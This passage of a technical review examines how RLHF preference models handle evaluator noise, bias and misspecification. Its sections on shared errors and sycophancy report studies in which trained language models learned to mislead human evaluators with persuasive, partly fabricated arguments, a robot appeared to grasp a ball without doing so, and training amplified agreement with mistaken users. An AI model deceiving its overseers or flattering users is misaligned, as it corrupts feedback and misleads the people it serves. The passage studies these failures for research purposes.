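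Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices towards partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not measurably shift them towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two alternative questions significantly increased agreement with the measure it was meant to elicit.

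The statistical tests overstate how certain these results are. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and the tests treated each person's roughly 50 answers as independent. Exclusions also differed between groups. In the main training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the group trained on regret.

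Training people to follow a model can also fail to improve the learned reward. People trained on partial return followed it more closely, but when the developer's model used partial return, their choices led to worse driving than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the hidden constant. The participants were also not fully convinced by partial return. Their average agreement with it was 4.2 on a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", compared with 6.3 for regret.

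The choice between partial return and regret matters less for most chatbot data, because evaluators usually compare complete responses to a single prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be more useful when language models carry out longer tasks. For example, an evaluator comparing two half-finished programs might prefer the one that does less so far but will be easier to complete.

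### How much inconsistency remains

A defender of the temperature model can accept all of these results, because Knox and colleagues kept the logistic formula and changed only the quantity inside it. If evaluators are consistent about prospects but the developer measures only reward earned so far, some of their consistent choices are counted as errors. Using the right quantity corrects this, and the fitted β may rise. For the hypothetical evaluator who matched the developer's measure on 70% of pairs, β would rise from 0.85 to whatever upper limit the fitting procedure allowed.

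A higher β is not a reliable sign of success, though, because changing the quantity being compared also changes the gaps between options. The two van segments differ by 1 in partial return but by 5 in regret. If people chose A 88% of the time, β would be −2 for partial return and 0.4 for regret. Both signs would reverse if they chose B 88% of the time. It is fairer to compare how well each model predicts new choices, as in the delivery experiment.

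By that standard, comparing a better quantity explained only part of the inconsistency. Replacing partial return with regret raised the equivalent choice rate from 69% to 74%, and fitting the weights raised it to 76%. Before rescaling, the fitted weight on partial return was 0.34 per dollar, so if two segments started and ended in equally good positions but one earned $1 more, people would choose that one only 58% of the time. With all three fitted weights, they would choose segment A in the van example 83% of the time, compared with 99% under the regret model with β = 1.

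Some of the remaining penalty comes from sources other than inconsistency. No model could reduce the penalty for an answer of "same" below 0.693, the penalty for a coin flip. The data also combine 50 people, who may have weighted prospects differently. Some probably misjudged the best route, since the game was designed to make this difficult. Repeated answers from the same people would help separate these explanations.

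Lapses don't seem to explain it. Knox and colleagues added a fixed probability of answering at random, like Christiano and colleagues' 10% but fitted to the data, and none of the three models predicted choices any better. But they had already excluded everyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep, which removed 35 of the 85 people who had passed the test of the rules. Lapses would show up in easy pairs like these, so the result suggests only that lapses were rare among the people who remained.

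People still disagreed with the target surprisingly often after training. Researchers asked people who had practised calculating partial return which path had the highest score so far, and their answers matched the correct ordering on only 75.5% of pairs. Ties may account for some of the mismatches, because short segments often earn the same amount. Still, people can probably make many errors even when they know which quantity to compare.

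### Beliefs about what the system can do

Regret assumes that the system will act perfectly after the segment ends. An evaluator who expects it to make mistakes may reasonably choose differently. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from the edge. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but the long one may be better for a driver who sometimes swerves.

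Their model replaces perfect future behaviour with the behaviour that the evaluator expects. For two single actions from the same position,

P(A over B) = σ(β(Q(A) − Q(B))),

where Q is the total reward the evaluator expects after each action. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that leads to a second decision. At that point, the system can make a winning move worth 10 or a losing move worth −10.

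| Evaluator's belief about the second decision | Expected reward of the risky action | Chooses the risky action, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system always wins | 10 | almost always |
| The system wins 80% of the time | 6 | 99.8% |
| The system wins 40% of the time | −2 | 12% |

These evaluators have the same reward function and the same β, but they choose differently because their beliefs differ. If half of them expected the system to win 80% of the time and half expected 40%, they would together choose the risky action 56% of the time. A single-temperature model with β = 1 would fit a gap of only 0.23, as if everyone were nearly indifferent. Fitting a separate reward function for each group would also misrepresent them, because the groups want the same thing and disagree only about the system's ability.

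Dandekar and colleagues used priming in a human study to change what participants believed about the system, and this changed the participants' preferences by a statistically significant amount. This is good evidence that such beliefs affect preferences, but statistical significance alone does not show how much of the inconsistency in ordinary preference data they cause.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should imagine the best behaviour that training can achieve with the available comparisons, not perfect behaviour. In their simulations, assuming a perfect system often led to worse results. They also prove that if an evaluator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward, where γ is the factor that discounts each later step. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 could reduce expected reward by up to 20. The proof assumes that evaluators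 make no random errors and that the system follows every preference exactly, so the limit is not a prediction of losses in real training.

### Beliefs about what the system did

Evaluators can also be wrong about the behaviour in front of them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it. Evaluators gave positive feedback, and the system learned the wrong behaviour.

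Lang and Forré propose interpreting this feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. They represent behaviour as a list of features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball, and assume that the evaluator attaches a fixed value to each one. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of the values of the features it actually has, while the evaluator's feedback is the sum for the features the evaluator believes it has.

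For example, suppose grasping a ball is worth 4 and holding the hand in front of it is worth 0. If holding the hand there looks like a grasp in the video, the evaluator gives it a score of 4. A developer who ignores the mistake will conclude that holding the hand in front of the ball is worth 4, but one who knows what the evaluator believed can conclude that grasping is worth 4 and train the system to do that instead.

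Even a developer who knows exactly what an evaluator believes may not be able to learn every value from the feedback. If every video that seems to show a grasp also seems to show a lift, the developer can learn only the combined value of grasping and lifting from the scores. This is harmless if the system can never do one without the other, but otherwise the developer cannot tell how to reward a grasp alone. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the videos to cover the combinations of features possible in the task.

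The harder problem is finding out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list all the features the person uses. They show that a less precise model can be enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and the main analysis assumes that the evaluator's scores are known without random error.

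A fitted β would not reveal the robot hand's mistake, because evaluators misled by the same camera angle would agree with each other and give the same answers if asked again.

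## Errors that most evaluators share

The last of the six claims is that people choose the better option more often than not. This is false when most evaluators make the same error, such as mistaking the robot hand's position for a grasp. The claim is also the reason for collecting more labels when the first ones are noisy.

### Why no temperature produces a wrong majority

For any β above zero, the formula gives the better option a probability above 50%. Lowering β brings this probability closer to 50% but never below it. Adding lapses can't bring it below 50% either, because random answers are right half the time. If 60% of evaluators choose B, every positive β implies that B is better, and the value of β affects only the estimated size of the difference.

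Now suppose B is worse than A by 1 unit of reward, but its extra length makes it look 2 units better than it is, so B seems better than A by 1 unit.

| Evaluators' β | One evaluator picks B | Most of 25 pick B | Most of 1,001 pick B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 60% | 94% |

With noisier evaluators, it takes more labels to reach the wrong conclusion, but more labels still make it more certain.

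A shared bias reverses the majority only when it is larger than the real difference. If B were worse by 3 instead of 1, 73% of evaluators with β = 1 would still choose A, compared with 95% if length had no effect. A small bias therefore produces wrong majorities mainly on close pairs.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions may push annotators in the same direction, and that quality checks based on agreement would not remove the resulting bias. Detecting this bias requires another way of knowing which option is better. Even then, a feature that sways most people may be something they value rather than a source of error.

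### Convincing mistakes

Errors are clearest in tasks where people are trying to find the truth. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some responses cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

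| Tone | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors for the tone in which the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures seem to come from only 50 to 60 responses for each tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be.

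Carelessness is also a poor explanation for why annotators missed most factual errors. In a related experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a response with one written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the replacement below the other response over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention.

A separate group rated overall quality, and its ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of causation is unclear, because good responses may also sound more assertive. The experiment shows that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, but not that most people prefer a false response to a true one.

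*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that a majority can be wrong. In one experiment, 35 people answered questions about long passages. Each person saw the passage, two possible answers and a language model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose the right answer. They earned $3 for a correct choice and $1.50 for a wrong one. In another experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The table shows how often people were wrong before and after the model was trained with rewards intended to imitate human approval.

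| Task | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model built from public votes on chatbots | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so on some questions people must have been more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one. No positive β allows this. If we gave every question a gap of 1, the fitted β would be −0.34. Differences in values can't explain the result, because the questions had known answers and people earned more for finding them. Some arguments were convincing because they cited evidence that the model had made up. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is too long for most people to read in full in three minutes.

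In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the cause of the increase. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. After they corrected these problems in the setting that used public votes and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the setting with 58.5% errors.

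This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It does less to defend the sixth claim, which is about how people choose when they see a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, regardless of why the model wrote it.

### Length and style

A preference for long responses is less clearly an error. In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted faults, crowdworkers rated 100-word answers containing several major factual errors above correct 50-word answers, by 1025 Elo points to 970. One of the answers with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. Experts rated the short, correct answers higher, by 1029 to 892. Under the Elo formula, crowdworkers would prefer the long, wrong answer about 58% of the time, and experts the short, correct one about 69% of the time.

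The ratings also show how much each group cared about length and accuracy.

| Effect in Elo points | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the longer correct answer over the shorter one | +121 | +133 |
| Effect of several major factual errors on the longer answer | −66 | −270 |
| Longer answer with errors, compared with the short correct one | +55 | −137 |

Experts and crowdworkers gave length about the same weight. This is reasonable, since a 50-word answer usually contains less useful detail than a 100-word one. The crowdworkers' mistake was giving too little weight to factual errors, and removing their preference for length would not fix that. Hosking and colleagues also found that people preferred longer responses only until repetition became a problem, which suggests that they were not simply rewarding length.

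Public comparison platforms, where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses, have many more votes but usually no correct answers to check them against. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that length is a dominant style factor in these votes, and that controlling for it substantially changes the ranking of models. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's comparison platform, describes many such effects as human judgement tendencies rather than annotation errors. It says that style's influence is hard to separate from genuine preference, but also that some users may not read both responses carefully before voting. Someone who skims and picks the longer response casts the same vote as someone who reads both and wants the detail. Asking some voters to judge the pair again after reading both responses would help to distinguish these two cases.

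A reward model's preferences may not reflect a bias that human evaluators share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* compared how often reward models and people preferred altered versions of a response. The mismatch was over 50% for vague or jargon-filled versions, but about 15% for more structured ones. A developer whose reward model favors jargon should therefore check the human labels before blaming the evaluators.

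### Agreement with the user

Evaluators may also prefer responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used these features to predict which response people preferred. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful responses.

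No single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, so a bias of that size could reverse the majority preference only on pairs that were close.

Sharma and colleagues also gave crowdworkers pairs of responses to 266 common misconceptions. One response corrected the user and explained why, while the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The persuasive arguments might explain their mistakes. A wish to have their own views confirmed is probably not the cause, since the crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs.

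A newer and larger analysis suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) had a language model grade how strongly each response supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. Its grades matched the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 test items. The last column below shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, excluding pairs in which both were equally agreeable.

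| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share more agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Agreement is often the right response, since a user who is correct should be told so. The next table separates some of these cases. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

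| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about moral or personal matters | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about moral or personal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The +23.4 figure from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison platform, is the best sign of a wrong majority in these datasets. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable response won considerably more often. But the voters had written the prompts themselves, and some may have wanted sympathy more than correction. The two responses also usually came from different models, so they probably differed in other ways too.

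The figure for the same kind of claim is slightly negative in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values. Its annotators came from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on who judges, which examples they see and what they are asked to do. If so, recruiting different evaluators or changing the task might remove a bias that would persist with more labels from the same source.

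Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that weak training makes a model agree with mistaken users more often if agreement earns a higher average reward than correction. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with mistaken users half the time, and agreement earns 0.24 more reward than correction. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 11, so the model agrees 92% of the time. This assumes that agreement and correction earn equal rewards apart from the bias. If people's preference for truth added more than 0.24 to the reward for correction, training would make the model agree less often.

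### Lowering β for suspect choices

Setting a separate β for each choice, as Horter and colleagues do, is one way to counteract a wrong majority. Their main test covered 29 cognitive biases, with one correct and one biased answer to each question. They set β by the formula

β = σ(30(0.4 − D)),

where D is the language model's estimate of the probability that a choice reflects a bias. As D rises from 30% to 50%, β falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The method therefore comes close to keeping some labels and deleting others.

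For each question, Horter and colleagues constructed three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, rather than collecting labels from people. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and measured how often the models answered correctly.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model before this training | 42.4% |
| Fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or a random β | about 1.7% |
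| β lowered for choices that looked biased | 67.6% |

Changing the fixed value of β tenfold made almost no difference, which clearly shows the majority problem. Random values of β also failed, because they were no lower for biased choices than for correct ones.

The variable β worked because the correct label for each question had a high β and the three biased labels usually had a low one. With β values of 0.95 and 0.05, one correct label outweighs three biased ones. With five biased labels for each correct one, the variable-β model's accuracy fell to 53.5%, still far above the fixed-β model's 1.8%.

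Lowering β gives a label less weight but cannot reverse it. If all four labels favoured the biased answer, that answer would still get the higher reward at any positive β. At β = 0, the labels would have no effect, and the reward would depend on what the network had learned from other questions. Horter and colleagues guaranteed one correct label for every question, but real evaluators might all miss the same error.

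It also matters that β depended on the answer chosen. Methods that set β from a question's difficulty give every answer to that question the same β, so the majority answer still wins. When Horter and colleagues tested this approach on a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% for a fixed β. Accuracy was 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer.

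The method's success depends on how well the language model identifies bias. For the 21 types of bias where it identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most one point. Relying on the language model is reasonable for probability puzzles, but riskier where it might treat a real preference, such as a wish for more detail, as a bias.

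### Adding the bias to the formula

Instead of discounting labels, a developer can include the feature that sways evaluators in the formula:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)) + γ(f(A) − f(B))).

Here f measures the feature, such as length, and γ is the strength of its effect on evaluators. Statisticians call a variable added this way a covariate. The developer estimates r and γ together, then trains the AI system on r alone.

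In the earlier example, B is worse by 1 and extra length adds 2 to a response's apparent value. Suppose β = 1 and the developer can make short and long versions of both responses without otherwise changing their quality.

| Longer response | Apparent advantage of A | Evaluators who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 73% |
| B | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |
| A | 1 + 2 = 3 | 95% |

The formula fits all three rows with a reward gap of 1 in A's favour and a length effect of 2. The corrected reward therefore ranks A first, although 73% of evaluators chose B in the original pair. No positive β could reverse the ranking in this way. But the developer needs some variation in length that is unrelated to quality, because the original pair alone is consistent with B being either a better response or a worse one that benefits from its length.

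Sharma and colleagues' analysis is a covariate model of this kind, with 23 features in place of a reward. It predicted new choices with 71.3% accuracy, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. In principle, a developer could drop the agreement term and keep the truthfulness term. But GPT-4 assigned the features, so if it missed a false statement in a confident response, the truthfulness term would not reflect it.

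Choices also can't show how much of a covariate's effect to remove. If half the effect of length came from useful detail, B's detail would be worth 1 unit and the two responses would be equally good, but the corrected reward would still put A ahead by 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 comparison in which two length corrections made reward less dependent on length but also less accurate at predicting preferences. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Correcting a single bias can also redirect training towards others, according to the same paper.

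Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to prevent training from making the model agree with mistaken users more often than it did at the start. In the example with the 0.24 bonus, a penalty of 0.24 would keep the rate at 50%. The method doesn't require estimating the ideal amount of agreement, but it leaves any bias in the starting model unchanged.

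Subtracting a fixed amount of reward doesn't work well when a feature makes errors harder to notice. Suppose a factual error should lower a response's reward by 4 units, and evaluators notice half of the errors in cautious responses but only a tenth in confident ones. An error then lowers the reward by an average of 2 units in a cautious response and 0.4 in a confident one. Subtracting 1.6 from every confident response would make the two reductions equal, but it would also penalize accurate responses, and an error would still lower the reward by only half as much as it should. To subtract the full 4 units for every error, the developer would need someone to find the errors that evaluators missed.

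## What a wrong noise model does to the learned reward

A model is misspecified when the data do not meet its assumptions. A developer can accept a misspecified model if it still learns nearly the right reward. Some kinds of misspecification leave the ranking of responses intact, while others produce a wrong ranking that no amount of data corrects.

### When the ranking survives

Suppose each response has one true reward, and the chance of choosing A over B follows a curve that rises with the gap between their rewards and treats the two responses symmetrically. If A has a higher reward than B, then A beats any third response more often than B does, so A has the higher average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitted logistic rewards rank responses by average win rate, so the fitted ranking is correct even if the true curve isn't logistic.

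At the best fit, the formula predicts exactly as many wins for each response as it had in the data. If the fit placed B above A, it would predict more wins for B than for A against the same opponents, which contradicts the data.

This argument has four conditions:

- one curve applies to every pair;
- every response meets opponents drawn at random in the same way;
- the model can give each response any score;
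- there is plenty of data.

The rectangle experiment violated the first condition, and the fitted model ranked one of two equal rectangles above the other. Ordinary preference data violate the other conditions. A typical prompt has only two responses, so a reward model has to learn a value for each feature and add the values up.

When a reward model adds up feature values, errors in the sizes of gaps can become errors in the ranking. Suppose avoiding a factual error is worth 8 units and an extra useful paragraph is worth 2. Evaluators have β = 1 but answer at random 10% of the time. If the model ignores the random answers and is fitted to pairs that differ in only one of these features, it values avoiding the error at 2.94 and the extra paragraph at 1.68. A response with two extra paragraphs and an error is 4 units worse than a plain, accurate one, but it is 0.42 better under the fitted values.

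### Why sizes matter

A system that takes risks needs more than a perfect ranking. Suppose an AI agent can either act at once or ask the user for confirmation. Asking is worth 0. Acting is worth 2 if it goes well and −8 if it deletes something important, which happens a quarter of the time. Acting is therefore worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should ask.

Now suppose the same evaluators, with β = 1 and 10% lapses, compare each pair of the three outcomes equally often. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.5 for acting successfully, 0 for asking and −2.4 for the deletion. The ranking is right, but under these rewards acting appears to be worth about 0.5 on average, so the agent acts rather than asks.

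The sizes of reward gaps also matter when developers penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. If a wrong noise model shrinks every gap by the same factor, developers can compensate by lowering the penalty weight. But lapses shrink large gaps more than small ones, so no single weight can compensate for them.

For example, suppose a starting model gives a safe response and a dangerous one equally often, and the safe one is better by 8 units. With a penalty weight of 1, ideal training on the true rewards would reduce the dangerous response to 0.03%. Training on the fitted gap of 2.94 leaves it at 5%, the rate at which careless evaluators picked it. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.37 brings the rate back to 0.03%, but it also exaggerates small preferences. The model would give a response that is better by only 1 unit 92% of the time instead of 73%.

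### A wrong β and a wrong discount

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far real behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions rather than from comparisons they make, and researchers in the field call the temperature formula the Boltzmann-rational model.

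According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the Boltzmann-rational model is in theory robust to many kinds of misspecification, while a model that assumes perfect choices is robust to none. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any error in β. Because β and the scale of the reward cannot be told apart, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, and rescaling does not change which behaviour maximises it.

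This seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues' finding that guessing β too high does harm. But they used a handful of answers and fixed the size of the candidate rewards, whereas the theory assumes complete knowledge of how the person behaves and allows rewards of any size.

By contrast, a small error in the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count, can make the learned reward badly wrong. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95 but the developer assumes 0.9. A reward function gives a bonus of 90 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted penalty is 90, so the two cancel and the room has no effect on behaviour. The developer therefore cannot use the data to rule this reward function out. With a factor of 0.95, the discounted penalty is 95, so each visit lowers the total reward by 5. If the bonus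 and penalty were both 1,000 times larger, they would still cancel at 0.9, but at 0.95 each visit would lower the total by 5,000, and avoiding the room could outweigh everything else.

This is the worst case over all the rewards that fit the behaviour. A fitting procedure that is biased toward small rewards would probably not produce such a strange one. A discount factor also matters little when evaluators compare complete chatbot responses, but it does matter when they judge parts of a long task.

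### Small errors in the model of the person

Nobody expects a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this, though they study people's actions rather than comparisons.

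The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but whose reward is far from the inferred one. The error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards.

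Their proof changes the person's behaviour only around the observed actions. Suppose someone picks 0.9 from the numbers between 0 and 1. Under the standard model, we would infer that this person values high numbers. But suppose people who value low numbers are a billion times as likely as the model assumes to pick from an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. They would still pick from it only about once in a thousand times, so their overall behaviour would hardly differ from the model. Yet the observed pick would be overwhelming evidence that the person values low numbers.

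Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the habit would have to match the data exactly. The construction also doesn't carry over to a single pairwise comparison, where the more likely answer has a probability of at least 50%, so no habit can make it a billion times as likely. A bias that lowers the choice rate for A from 52% to 48% reverses the ranking but changes the fitted gap by only 0.16.

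The encouraging result bounds the average squared error in the reward parameters:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence is the KL divergence, which measures how far the person's action probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the bound. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The proof requires c to be positive everywhere, for both the person and the model. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this rule.

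For a single comparison with β = 1, the logistic curve gives c = 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.0003 at a gap of 8, so the bound is about 750 times looser if gaps that large are possible. This fits the effect of lapses, which distort large gaps the most.

Hong and colleagues also derive a linear bound for errors in the discount factor, although such errors can be disastrous according to the theory of inverse reinforcement learning. The results differ because they assume that only one reward fits the person's behaviour, which excludes rewards like the one for the room. Their bound can also be too loose to be useful. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it guarantees only that the divergence is at most 400.

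Hong and colleagues found that errors in the assumed human model made the learned reward worse gradually, with no sign of sudden failure. In three small grid worlds, simulated people undervalued later rewards or overestimated their control, and the reward error grew with the size of the bias. The team then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model became more like the network. This is modest evidence about real people, since it pools ten players into one network and infers a single number.

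### Getting the type of bias wrong

Even if error in the learned reward grows gradually as the noise model gets less accurate, a very inaccurate model can still cause large errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases in 20 small random environments. They measured how much probability a learner assigned to the true reward, out of 64 candidates, after watching up to 30 steps of behaviour. A learner that assumed the people followed the temperature formula with β = 10 could do worse than one that gave every candidate equal probability.

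In one of their examples, a person who plans only a few steps ahead takes a small nearby reward without considering a larger one farther away. Under the temperature formula, this would be an unlikely mistake if the distant reward were much larger, so the learner concludes that the two rewards are similar. More observations of the same behaviour strengthen this false conclusion.

Some of the harm probably came from setting β as high as 10, since Ghosal and colleagues avoided much of the loss by fitting β instead. Modeling the bias, even approximately, can also help. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than using the temperature formula.

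If the learner models a person's bias correctly, the bias can even help it identify their reward. One driving simulation had four possible rewards. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify the reward, while one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none, because the same manoeuvre was best under all four. These results come from simulations, partly because nobody could check an inferred reward against a real person's true one.

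### How much average welfare can suffer

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how poorly a trained system can serve people on average when they want different things. It defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people could end up with a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

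In their model, each person follows the logistic formula with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. This range gives β a definite meaning, because the strongest possible preference has log-odds of β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited people. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF without a penalty for drifting is at most the square of this number.

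| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose about 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but because the logistic curve flattens, it does not shift choices ten times as much. With the right split between the groups, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. The data therefore do not distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is about 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

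The distortion approaches 1 as β falls, because the curve is nearly straight for weak preferences, so choice rates reflect average utility. As in the earlier pooling example, noisier people reveal more about how strongly they feel, but learning from them takes more data because each answer carries less information.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the result much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction uses three responses, and it works with these values for β = 10:

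| | Minority (5 people in 10,000) | Everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0 | 1 | almost 1 |

C beats both A and B nearly every time. But B beats C about 5.5 times in 10,000, because of the minority, while A beats C only 3.7 times. If C appears 10,000 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, these rare wins determine the ranking, and the fitted reward puts B above A. This would be harmless if the model could produce C. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the penalty prevents a large change, training favors B over A, although A is 200 times as valuable on average.

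Nash learning from human feedback, the game-based approach mentioned earlier for circular preferences, does better. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion for any comparisons and any penalty. In the example, people prefer A to B 73% of the time, so a system that always gave B would lose to one that gave A.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, finds that the exponential growth in distortion comes from comparing responses that the starting model hardly ever produces. For a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards, it shows that distortion grows only in proportion to β when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer who collects comparisons of the model's own responses is therefore much safer from this distortion than one who reuses comparisons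 of other models' responses.

These figures are all worst cases and do not estimate the loss in a typical dataset. But they show that the loss can persist with unlimited data, even if every person follows the logistic formula exactly.

### Simulated mistakes in robot training

Before 2025, most experiments on faulty comparisons used simulated robots and scripted evaluators. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with one perfect evaluator and five imperfect ones.

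| Evaluator | How it departs from perfect answers |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Follows the logistic formula with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the gap |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip, with each earlier step counting 10% less |

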